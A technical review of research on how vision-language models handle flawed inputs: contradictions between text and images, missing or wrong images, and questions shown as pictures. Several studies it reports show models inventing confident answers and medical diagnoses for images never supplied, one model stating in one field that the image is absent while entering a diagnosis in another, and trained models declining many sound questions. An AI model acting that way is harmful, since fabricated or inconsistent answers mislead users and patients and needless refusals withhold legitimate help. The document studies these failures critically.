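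Two of the judges were also among the models tested. Leaving out judges from the same company as the model being graded hardly changed the ranking. The wording of the prompt also made little difference, with detection rates moving by at most 2.7 points across three versions and three models.

In the detection step, the judges saw the question and the response but not the description of the planted flaw, so they could count an objection to something else as a detection. Gemini-3-Pro's diagnostic precision on degraded images averaged between 0.28 and 0.36 out of 2, so at least 64 percent of the judges' scores must have been zero. A score of zero means that the explanation had nothing to do with the real flaw. The model's true detection rate for blurred and warped images is therefore well below the published 15 to 22 percent.

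A small extra experiment also shows that objecting to an input is easier than finding everything wrong with it. Given 50 inputs with two flaws each, the three Qwen3-VL models objected to about three quarters of them, but none identified both flaws in more than 27 percent.

### The order of difficulty differs between models

On average, models detected 39.0 percent of contradictions within the text, 30.7 percent of those between text and image, and 12.4 percent of those between two images. The table shows how closely four of the models follow this order. Its figures are percentages of flaws detected.

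| Flaw | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | 49.5 | 41.0 | 83.1 | 24.8 |
| Contradiction between text and image | 70.1 | 21.8 | 66.9 | 16.2 |
| Contradiction between two images | 20.8 | 3.1 | 34.7 | 3.5 |
| Degraded image, light | 22.0 | 8.0 | 42.0 | 8.7 |
| Degraded image, medium | 17.9 | 11.0 | 51.4 | 8.7 |
| Degraded image, severe | 15.4 | 19.8 | 46.2 | 9.9 |
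| Missing image | 28.7 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 44.7 |
| Missing instruction | 9.3 | 69.7 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| Mismatched image | 83.3 | 74.0 | 93.0 | 38.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro detected more contradictions between text and image than within the text, by about 20 points. Gemini-3-Flash also detected more between text and image, while the other 12 models detected more within the text. All 14 were worst at detecting contradictions between two images.

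On average, the models detected 30.7 percent of contradictions between text and image, but their scores fell into two separate groups. Two Gemini-3 and three Qwen3-VL models scored between 44 and 70 percent, while the other nine scored between 9 and 22 percent. The median model detected about 33 percent of contradictions within the text, 17 percent between text and image, and 8 percent between two images.

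The models rank differently on detecting missing inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected less than a tenth as many contradictions between images as Qwen3-VL-235B, but it pointed out a missing image about as often and a missing instruction far more often. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the 14 models at comparing text with an image, usually didn't point out that an image was missing. A low score on missing instructions isn't necessarily a failure, because describing an image sent without text, or solving the exercise it shows, may also be a sensible response.

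The flat average for degraded images also hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected more often as the damage increased, and with 150 to 182 images per level, the increase is unlikely to be chance. Gemini-3-Pro objected less often, but the decline is small enough to be chance. The average may stay flat partly because the annotators kept only unanswerable questions. Even light damage had to hide something the model needed, so the levels differ mainly in how much else is hidden.

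The models also responded differently once they had detected a flaw. Qwen3-VL-235B tended to repair the question by stating an assumption and answering on that basis. It did so for 37 percent of all flawed inputs, compared with an average of 14 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often asked the user to clarify, doing so for 23 percent.

### Were the contradictions equally easy to notice?

Li and colleagues' results don't support their claim that flaws found only in the image are a universal blind spot. A mismatched image was the second easiest flaw for models to detect and a missing image the third, and the researchers created both by altering the image. Detecting a mismatched image requires the model to compare text and image, as does detecting a contradiction between them. But models noticed a question about the skull base paired with a geometric diagram much more often than a number in the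 text that differed from a table. The size of the flaw seems to matter at least as much as which input the researchers altered.

The three kinds of contradiction are more alike, but the researchers did not match their size either. These examples come from the test:

- **Within the text:** a question about an increase in government spending defines the increase as "a reduction in government expenditure".
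- **Between text and image:** the text gives a company's direct labor cost as $35,000, and the table in the image gives $25,000.
- **Between two images:** one figure labels a metal bar as 50 mm long, and an otherwise similar figure labels it as 66 mm long.

The drop from 39.0 to 30.7 percent is the easier one to interpret. An AI model created both kinds of flaw by rewriting the text, and the main difference is that detecting the second kind also requires reading the image. But the two sets use different questions, and no one checked that the contradictions were equally obvious.

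The 30.7 and 12.4 percent results come from conditions that differ in several ways. The first used rewritten text, while the second used image editing and gave the model an extra picture. The instructions for the text contradictions required a conflict that couldn't be resolved by trusting one side, while those for the image editor asked for a change to a single detail that would change the answer. The researchers also didn't add a sentence saying that both pictures showed the same thing. The question about the bar still refers to "the figure", as it did when there was only one, so a model might reasonably take the second figure for a different case or an accidental attachment.

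*MMPCBench* also has no prompted condition. A model that misses the conflict between the two bar lengths may have been unable to read the labels, or it may have read both without comparing them. Asking the same models whether the figures agree would help distinguish these explanations. This comparison was informative on RUMS, where GPT-4o did no better at finding contradictions in screenshots when asked about them directly.

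### A closer match that gives a different order

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, kept the question the same and varied only the form of the conflicting evidence. They took 500 photographs with a question about each, such as what a person is doing. For every photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that agreed with it on that point and one that didn't, and an image generator turned the false description into a picture. This gave three versions of each conflict:

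- **Two texts:** the true description and the false one.
- **Two images:** the photograph and the generated picture.
- **Text and image:** the photograph and the false description.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, which are older than the models in *MMPCBench*. These models detected conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts, but did much worse when a text conflicted with an image. Detection rates were 90 percent for conflicts within one kind of input and as low as 3 percent across the two. Telling the models to report any conflict, or asking them whether the two sources would give the same answer, raised the rates but did not change this pattern.

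Poor image reading can't be the main problem in this study, since the models had no special difficulty with two images. The researchers attribute the problem to the models giving text much more attention weight than images, which lets the text dominate the answer. When they increased the weight on the image, detection of conflicts between text and image rose by 18 points. Detection also improved when they trained a model on examples that each combined an ordinary text task with an ordinary image task. This model detected about twice as many cross-modal conflicts as one trained on the same tasks separately, even though none of the training examples contained a deliberate conflict.

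Both studies find that conflicts within a text are usually easier to detect than conflicts between a text and an image. Their results differ for pairs of images, and differences in design probably explain much of this. Wu and colleagues' two pictures show entirely different scenes, while those in *MMPCBench* may differ in only one label. Wu and colleagues also score more leniently. They count a conflict as detected if a reader could infer from the response that the sources suggest different answers, so "the first person is skiing and the second is snowboarding" would probably pass. Li and colleagues would count that response as a miss, because it doesn't state that anything is wrong with the input.

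So neither order is a fixed property of vision-language models. An experiment to settle the matter would use Wu and colleagues' three matched versions with differences of equal size, require the model to object explicitly, and include pairs that agree.

### False alarms on sound questions

Li and colleagues did test sound questions, although these don't count toward the main ranking. They started with the original questions from which the flawed ones were made and kept 639 that passed a separate check, because some questions in the source collections had defects of their own. Seven of the 14 models answered both the sound and the flawed version of each.

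The first three columns of figures below are from the paper. PCQ-F1 is the F1 over sound and flawed questions together, multiplied by the quality score used in PCQ. The last column applies the formula from the first part of this report, assuming one question in twenty is flawed. All figures are percentages except PCQ-F1, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Flaws detected | False alarms | PCQ-F1 | Justified objections if 1 in 20 questions is flawed |
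|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8 | 18.8 | 52.1 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 1.6 | 49.5 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7 | 20.3 | 47.6 | 13 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 38.3 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6 | 21.8 | 44.2 | 11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 34.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2 | 0.9 | 37.2 | 59 |

Qwen3-VL-235B objected to about 120 of the 639 sound questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 10 and Gemini-3-Pro to 8. The Qwen models' lead in the main ranking therefore comes partly from objecting more often in general. On PCQ, the three Qwen models take the first three places. On PCQ-F1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moves from fourth to second, and Gemini-3-Pro overtakes the smallest Qwen model. Ranking by F1 alone leaves the order unchanged.

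These scores still favor models that object readily, because half of the questions are flawed. If only one in twenty were flawed, about six out of seven objections from Qwen3-VL-235B would be mistaken. Its F1 would fall from 66 to 23 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro would both score about 47 percent. All three Qwen models would rank below the other four.

The false alarms also make the comparison by location less certain for the Qwen models. The judges didn't check detections against the planted flaw, so some of the 34.7 percent that Qwen3-VL-235B scored on pairs of images may be objections it would have made without the flaw. The sound versions of those questions have only one image, so they don't show how often a model objects to two images that agree. Gemini-3-Pro objects to few sound questions, which makes its 20.8 percent harder to explain by false alarms.

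False alarms in this test usually caused the user little trouble. No model completely refused more than one of the 639 sound questions without good reason, so the typical false alarm was an unnecessary correction or question. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), a newer test of questions about text, numbers and tables in images, also includes sound questions to measure how often models wrongly refuse.

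## Questions about a missing or wrong image

A model can receive a sensible question with the image missing or wrong. An upload may fail, a hospital system may send a patient's details without the scan, or a user may attach yesterday's screenshot. In *MMPCBench*, researchers removed the images from exam questions, and models pointed out the problem 46 percent of the time on average. In other tests from 2026, the figure ranged from zero to nearly 100 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. Researchers call a confident answer a mirage if it describes an image the user never supplied, or if the supplied image doesn't show what the question is about.

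These experiments alter the image. If the experimenters remove it, the model receives no visual tokens. If they replace it with a black one, the model receives visual tokens with no useful information. If they swap in an image from another question, the model receives ordinary visual tokens about the wrong thing. Only the last case requires the model to compare the image with the text.

Researchers studied wrong images before missing ones. In 2016, Ray and colleagues paired photographs with random questions. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Unsolvable Problem Detection, a 2024 test, shuffled the images and questions within a benchmark and checked whether vision-language models withheld an answer.

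### Detailed answers about pictures nobody sent

The name "mirage" comes from *Mirage*, a March 2026 Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, handwriting and satellite views. Each question asks about a picture, as in "What is the license plate number shown?", but the researchers sent the models only the text. They added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could also make sense without a picture, and gave no other instructions.

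GPT-5 graded the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. All the models tested, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked what tissue a microscope slide showed.

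Ordinary test instructions made mirages more common. When the researchers told the models to base their statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat products than through their developer interfaces, but adding the same line removed most of that advantage. The line is false because no image is attached, so a model has to contradict the text to reply correctly.

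Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both common, but diseases were more common in total. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers probably encouraged this by stating in the prompt that there was one attachment and asking for a "final diagnosis". The skew towards disease is still dangerous in software that loses a scan without warning anyone, though the experiment covered only one model.

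### Test scores without the pictures

A mirage can contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six well-known benchmarks without the images. On average, the models' scores were 70 to 80 percent as high as with the images. A later part of the paper gives the number of questions that three of these models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. Those counts give the following accuracies, in percent.

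| Model | MicroVQA, with images | MicroVQA, without | MedXpertQA-MM, with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without | MMMU-Pro, with images | MMMU-Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 68.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 77.8 | 37.9 | 81.0 | 44.6 |

The paper reports that every model's accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy it gained when the images were included. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM.

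The 70 to 80 percent figure also includes lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM offers five options, so random guessing scores 20 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 45.5 points above that level with images and 23.9 points above it without them, so it kept about two thirds of its total score but only about half of its advantage over guessing.

Guessing matters even more when researchers combine results from several models. Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that at least one model answers correctly without the image, which removed 74 to 77 percent of these three benchmarks. If three models guessed at random among five options, this rule would delete 49 percent of the questions even from a test where every question requires the image. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five commercial and open models on ten collections of questions. It flagged 61.0 percent of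 the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9 percent that random guessing would have flagged. It flagged 17.5 percent of the open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

A small text-only model provides better evidence that some benchmarks can be answered without their images. Asadi and colleagues trained the model, which has 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every large vision-language model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the result is weak evidence about medical skill. But it does show that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove a model used the X-rays.

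### Guessing openly and guessing silently

To find questions whose text gives away the answer, developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, and its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they sent the question alone. On MMMU-Pro, the instruction to guess lowered accuracy in 23 of the 30 subjects and raised it in five. Asking for guesses therefore underestimates how many questions a model can answer from the text.

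Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model acting as if it had an image uses patterns in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess without one. That is possible, but they tested one model with one wording, and the instruction to guess may make the model reason less carefully.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) examines models' internal activations instead. It labels suspected mirages by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. In two open models, simple classifiers could predict this label from the activations, but a classifier that used only the text could not. The paper argues that there are two separate kinds of failure, which Ahmed and colleagues summarize as a false internal image and a bias from the text. As with the probes that detected contradictory captions, the classifiers' success doesn't show that the models use this information when they answer.

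### Questions that are hard to answer blind

Models do poorly on some question sets without the pictures. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on a question's wording, using 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions about each picture, three based to different degrees on the original question and one based on the picture alone. Without the pictures, six open models answered only about 1 to 9 percent of the questions correctly. Even on the original questions, they scored 5 to 9 percent without the pictures and 40 to 69 percent with them.

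All eleven models in the study did worst on the questions written from the picture alone. For example, Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8 percent on the original questions to 10.0 percent. Singla and colleagues read drops like this as a sign that models rely on the wording. But the text alone contributed at most 9 points on the original questions, so the loss of helpful wording can't explain a 40-point drop. The new questions were also much harder, since the instructions asked for "extremely challenging" ones, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8 percent of the generated answers.

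The paper also reports that open models fell furthest on these questions. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, scored highest of all eleven, at 42.0 percent.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the new questions, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on questions from other sources rose from 40.9 percent to between 48.6 and 58.4 percent, depending on the kind of question used in training. They conclude that training reduces reliance on text. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, because a model can also improve by reasoning better about the images.

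### A study in which models usually declined

A Carnegie Mellon study from mid-2026 gives a very different impression from Phantom-0. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three models for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a "skin mole", but attached no image. Each request included one of 12 patient descriptions, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man," or none, and 100 repetitions of each version produced 11,700 responses. According to the university's summary, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the models declined 82 percent of the time because there was no image and invented a diagnosis the other 18 percent.

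The average combines very different rates for the individual models. Adding up Vohra's rates for each group shows that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in roughly half of its responses, Claude Opus 4.7 in about 4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in less than 1 percent. GPT-5.4 therefore produced about nine tenths of the invented diagnoses.

The models had no picture to diagnose from, but the patient's description strongly affected their answers. Claude always declined to diagnose the mole when the prompt gave no description, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 percent of responses when the prompt described a 65-year-old white man. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined every time. The change had much less effect on GPT-5.4, whose most common diagnosis, a harmless skin growth, went from 62 to 65 percent in the group Vohra retested. GPT-5.4 also diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory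 disease, in 77 percent of the X-ray responses for 32-year-old Black patients. Melanoma is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis among Black Americans, so Vohra doesn't claim to separate bias from knowledge of how common the diseases are.

Claude sometimes noticed that the image was missing but gave a diagnosis anyway. Each response had separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that there was no image but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. A program that reads only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma and miss the warning.

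### Why the rates differ

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Phantom-0 | Carnegie Mellon study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Questions | 200 questions in 20 categories | A request for a diagnosis, with three kinds of medical picture |
| What the prompt says about an image | Nothing beyond the question, in the basic version | "number of image attachments: 1" |
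| Way to decline | In the model's own words | A field for whether an image is present, and a diagnosis field that can stay empty |
| What counts as a mirage | No mention of a missing image and no uncertainty | A diagnosis in the diagnosis field |

Two of these differences should have made the Carnegie Mellon rate higher. Asadi and colleagues found that the line about attachments makes mirages more common. Their scoring is also more lenient, since it would have excused the 62 melanoma responses whose reasoning mentioned the missing image.

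The form is a more likely explanation. Having to fill in whether an image is present reminds a model to check, which makes this closer to prompted than unprompted detection. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a reminder on 14 models. It paired each question with its own picture, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of a different kind and a black one. Models first answered with an ordinary prompt, then with one that also asked them to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank. The paper reports mirages as a share of all inputs, including the quarter with the right picture. The percentages below divide its figures by 0.75 to give mirages as a share of inputs with a wrong or black picture.

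| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to classify the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 23.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 99.6 | 79.5 |

Some of the drop comes from a change in scoring. With the ordinary prompt, a judge looked only for signs of uncertainty, so a reply that correctly described the wrong picture still counted as a mirage. With the other prompt, only the model's classification mattered. Being newer than the Phantom-0 models doesn't make GPT-5.4 reliable, since the same model invented diagnoses about half the time in Vohra's tests.

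Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly had the opposite effect, raising the rate of mirages on blank and wrong pictures from 44.7 to 89.9 percent. Prompts seem to reduce mirages when they leave room for an objection and increase them when they demand a bare answer.

The model version may matter too. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis, and Vohra asked Gemini 3.1 Pro in nearly the same words. Gemini 3 Pro usually made up a disease, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. The two tests also used different formats, so we can't tell from them whether the version or the format caused the difference.

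How often a model declines also depends heavily on the kind of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, and includes a run with the images removed. In that run, Gemma-4-31B declined all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 that involved counting. Three other open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, never declined. In Ahmed and colleagues' run without images, five models declined an average of 49 percent of questions about text in photographs and almost none about microscope images. A model therefore has no single mirage rate. Phantom-0's 60 percent and the Carnegie Mellon study's 18 percent each describe a particular mix of questions and prompts, as does OpenAI's missing-image test, which a later section covers.

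### Why ordinary training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. During training, a model assigns a probability to the correct answer, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The lowest average loss that a model can reach without looking at the image exceeds the lowest it can reach with the image by

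*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. *I* is the information that the image adds once the question is known, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Take a yes-or-no question whose answer the image always settles, so that a model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of zero. Suppose that for questions worded like this one, the answer is yes 90 percent of the time. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is then

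−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33 nats.

If yes and no are equally common, the lowest average loss the model can reach without the image is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. When the text predicts the answer 90 percent of the time, using the image can reduce the training loss by less than half that amount. At 99 percent, it can reduce the loss by only about 0.06 nats.

By this argument, a model might be able to ignore some images with little penalty. But models don't necessarily ignore images in general, since even a penalty of 0.33 nats favors using the image, and the penalty is much larger for many questions. Ahmed and colleagues found that images raised accuracy by 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM but by 77 points on questions about scanned documents.

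Ahmed and colleagues also argue that ordinary training data always comes with the right picture, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do without one. Nothing in training rewards it for declining to answer. They suggest that the model fills in the most likely picture given the question and answers about that. Images of diseases are common in medical collections because doctors save noteworthy cases, which would explain the skew toward illness.

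The evidence for this account is mixed. If ignoring the image barely reduces accuracy where the text predicts the answer, models should answer most readily without a picture on the collections where the picture adds least. Across 50 pairs of model and collection, the correlation between how readily models answered without the picture and how much it added was −0.41, as predicted. But the correlation almost disappeared within multiple-choice questions (−0.07) and within open-ended ones (−0.05), so most of the pattern reflects the format of the question. The claim about training data has stronger support, from experiments that changed that data.

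### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' training method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), was published in October 2026 and has two stages. In the first, they train only the small network that passes visual information to the language model. For each question, it learns to produce image vectors that are more similar to the question's text when the picture is the right one than when it is one of four wrong ones. The second stage trains small additions to the language model on 3,000 questions, each shown four times:

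- **With the right picture:** the target is the correct answer.
- **With a black picture:** the target is a reply that the image is blank.
- **With a wrong picture of the same kind,** such as another patient's X-ray: the target is a reply that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
- **With a wrong picture of a different kind:** the target is that same reply.

The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models, some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. They tested each on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. A GPT-5.5 judge received a caption of the picture the model had actually been given, so a reply that accurately described the wrong picture did not count as a mirage. The models produced mirages on 45.0 to 88.2 percent of the bad pictures before training and on 2.9 to 18.1 percent after.

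The table shows the average of four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent.

| Picture | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, different kind | Mirages | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirages | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Right | Questions declined | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Nearly all the remaining mirages occur when the wrong picture is of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's X-ray. Spotting this can require a close reading of both the question and the image, while a black picture, or a receipt in place of an X-ray, is easy to recognize. The test used black pictures in place of missing ones, so the 0.4 percent figure doesn't directly apply to attachments that never arrived.

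The last row shows the share of questions with good pictures that each run declined, which ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent across the four runs. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most. The lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9 percent, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3 percent of questions with good pictures. If one picture in twenty were missing or wrong, at most about a quarter of the average Qwen run's refusals would be justified.

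The judge's mirage rates are probably somewhat too high. Two people labeled 420 replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a third settled their disagreements. Weighted to match the full set of replies, their labels gave a mirage rate of 39.4 percent before training and 11.8 percent after it, compared with the judge's 44.8 and 13.9 percent. The improvement from training is about the same size by either measure.

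### Which part of the training works

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training examples. The figures are again percentages.

| Training examples | Mirages, all bad pictures | Black | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | Good pictures declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right pictures only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
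| Right and black pictures | 61.1 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| Right pictures, some with false premises in the text | 73.9 | 82.2 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 1.4 |
| All four kinds of picture | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Ordinary training with the correct images more than doubled the mirage rate. This fits the argument that such training never rewards a model for declining to answer, but the short answers in the training examples may also have taught the model to reply without comment.

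The rows with unanswerable questions and false premises show that, for this model at least, learning to object to defective text about a good picture did not teach it to object to a bad picture. Both trained versions produced far more mirages than the original model. Training on one kind of bad picture didn't always carry over to another either, since a model trained on black pictures still accepted more than 90 percent of wrong ones.

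The table also raises doubts about the mathematical part of the paper. Ahmed and colleagues prove that adding a certain term to the loss rules out any model that ignores the image. The term measures how much each picture raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a blank picture, and rewards the model when the right picture raises it most. But the first stage of TIDE doesn't train on that term. It compares the picture with the question and never uses the answer, so the theorem doesn't apply. When the researchers trained a model on the theorem's term in a side experiment, mirages stayed near their original level. One reason is that the term compares pictures only with each other, so the model never learns what to reply to a blank one.

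The first stage may not be necessary. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 percent. In one comparison on the same questions, the mirage rate was 6.1 percent with the second stage alone and 6.0 percent with both stages, but the model declined to answer for 22.2 percent of good pictures with the second stage alone and 29.2 percent with both. TIDE's success is therefore evidence for training on bad pictures rather than for the theorem.

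The effect extends beyond the training material. When the researchers left one of their ten collections out of the second stage, the model's mirage rate on that collection averaged 9.0 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the full method. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, mirages fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent and accuracy hardly changed. The model had learned when to decline but had not become noticeably better at reading pictures. Its accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the picture, was 56.2 percent before training and 56.7 percent after it.

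Simpler remedies can reduce mirages just as much, but they reject more good pictures or lose more correct answers. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the picture doesn't support an answer cut its mirages to 7.0 percent, but the model then declined 38.0 percent of questions with good pictures. Asking it to judge the picture first cut mirages to 0.8 percent, but it then declined 71.4 percent of questions with good pictures. A separate program that blocks the answer when the picture and question don't match did about as well as TIDE, with 6.0 percent mirages and 25.8 percent of good pictures rejected. With this filter, the model correctly answered 38.4 percent of questions with good pictures, compared with 45.4 percent for the trained model, because a filter can withhold answers but can't improve them.

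## The same content typed or shown as an image

A user can type a question or send a screenshot of it. The words are the same, so if a model answers differently, the form must be responsible. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier comparisons, in which the misleading claim was usually plainer in the text than in the image. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use this control, but nearly all measure how well models answer questions with true premises, not whether they detect false ones.

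### Exam questions as pictures of text

In *Reading, Not Thinking* (March 2026), Sun, Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Five of the sets covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and for these they turned each typed question into an image of black text on a white background. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For the last column, the model transcribed the image in one run and solved the problem from its own transcription in another.

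| Model | Typed | Image alone | Image plus typed instruction | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 55.1 |

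Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the problems came as images, but three of the other models hardly changed and two did slightly better. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94.8 percent of the problems from its own transcriptions, so poor reading can't explain its drop. The gap was smaller on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where six of the seven models lost less than 8 points or improved. Changing the typeface moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and imitation handwriting lowered it the most.

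Models answered questions about research papers better from images of the original pages than from typed text. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9 to 77.3 percent, an improvement that Sun and colleagues attribute to the many documents in the models' training data. But the content may not have been identical. Sun and colleagues say they removed questions about figures and tables, yet their appendix gives the same scores for a subset described as depending on them. A typed version without the figures would put the model at a disadvantage.

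### Did the models stop reasoning?

Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for questions shown as images. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour. The model worked out from the typed version that she had one hour left for the last 6 miles, and answered 6. It wrote only "12" when given the image. Pixtral's responses were also shorter for images, averaging 23 characters compared with 115 for typed questions.

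Sun and colleagues then classified 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1 percent of the errors on typed questions and 16.7 percent of those on images. The share of formatting errors rose from 5.9 to 8.0 percent, while the shares for wrong facts and faulty reasoning barely changed. The researchers conclude that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses the step-by-step work that would catch mistakes.

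The error analysis only weakly supports this conclusion. The figures are shares of all errors, so if the total rises, a constant share of reasoning errors still means more of them. Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate on GSM8K rose from 6 to 69 percent. An answer of "12" with no working also doesn't show whether the model misread the problem, reasoned badly or miscalculated. The grading instructions assigned any error involving numbers to the calculation category, so unexplained wrong answers to mathematics problems would tend to be counted as calculation errors.

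The prompt may have caused some of the brevity. It told models to "enclose only the final answer" in a pair of markers, which allows working outside the markers but which models could easily take as a request to skip it. Pixtral solved only 3.8 percent of the typed problems but 55.1 percent of its own transcriptions of them. The words should have been nearly the same, so something other than the form of the question must have made a large difference, probably whether the model showed its working.

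A training experiment by Sun and colleagues provides better evidence. They collected a model's correct solutions to typed problems, then trained the same model to produce those solutions when the problems were shown as images. They trained only the language model and kept the vision encoder fixed. The table shows the gap between accuracy on typed problems and accuracy on images, in percentage points.

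| Model | Training questions | GSM8K gap before | GSM8K gap after | MMLU gap before | MMLU gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 62.9 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | 62.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | 35.5 | 0.2 | 25.9 | 7.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | 35.5 | 2.6 | 25.9 | 1.5 |

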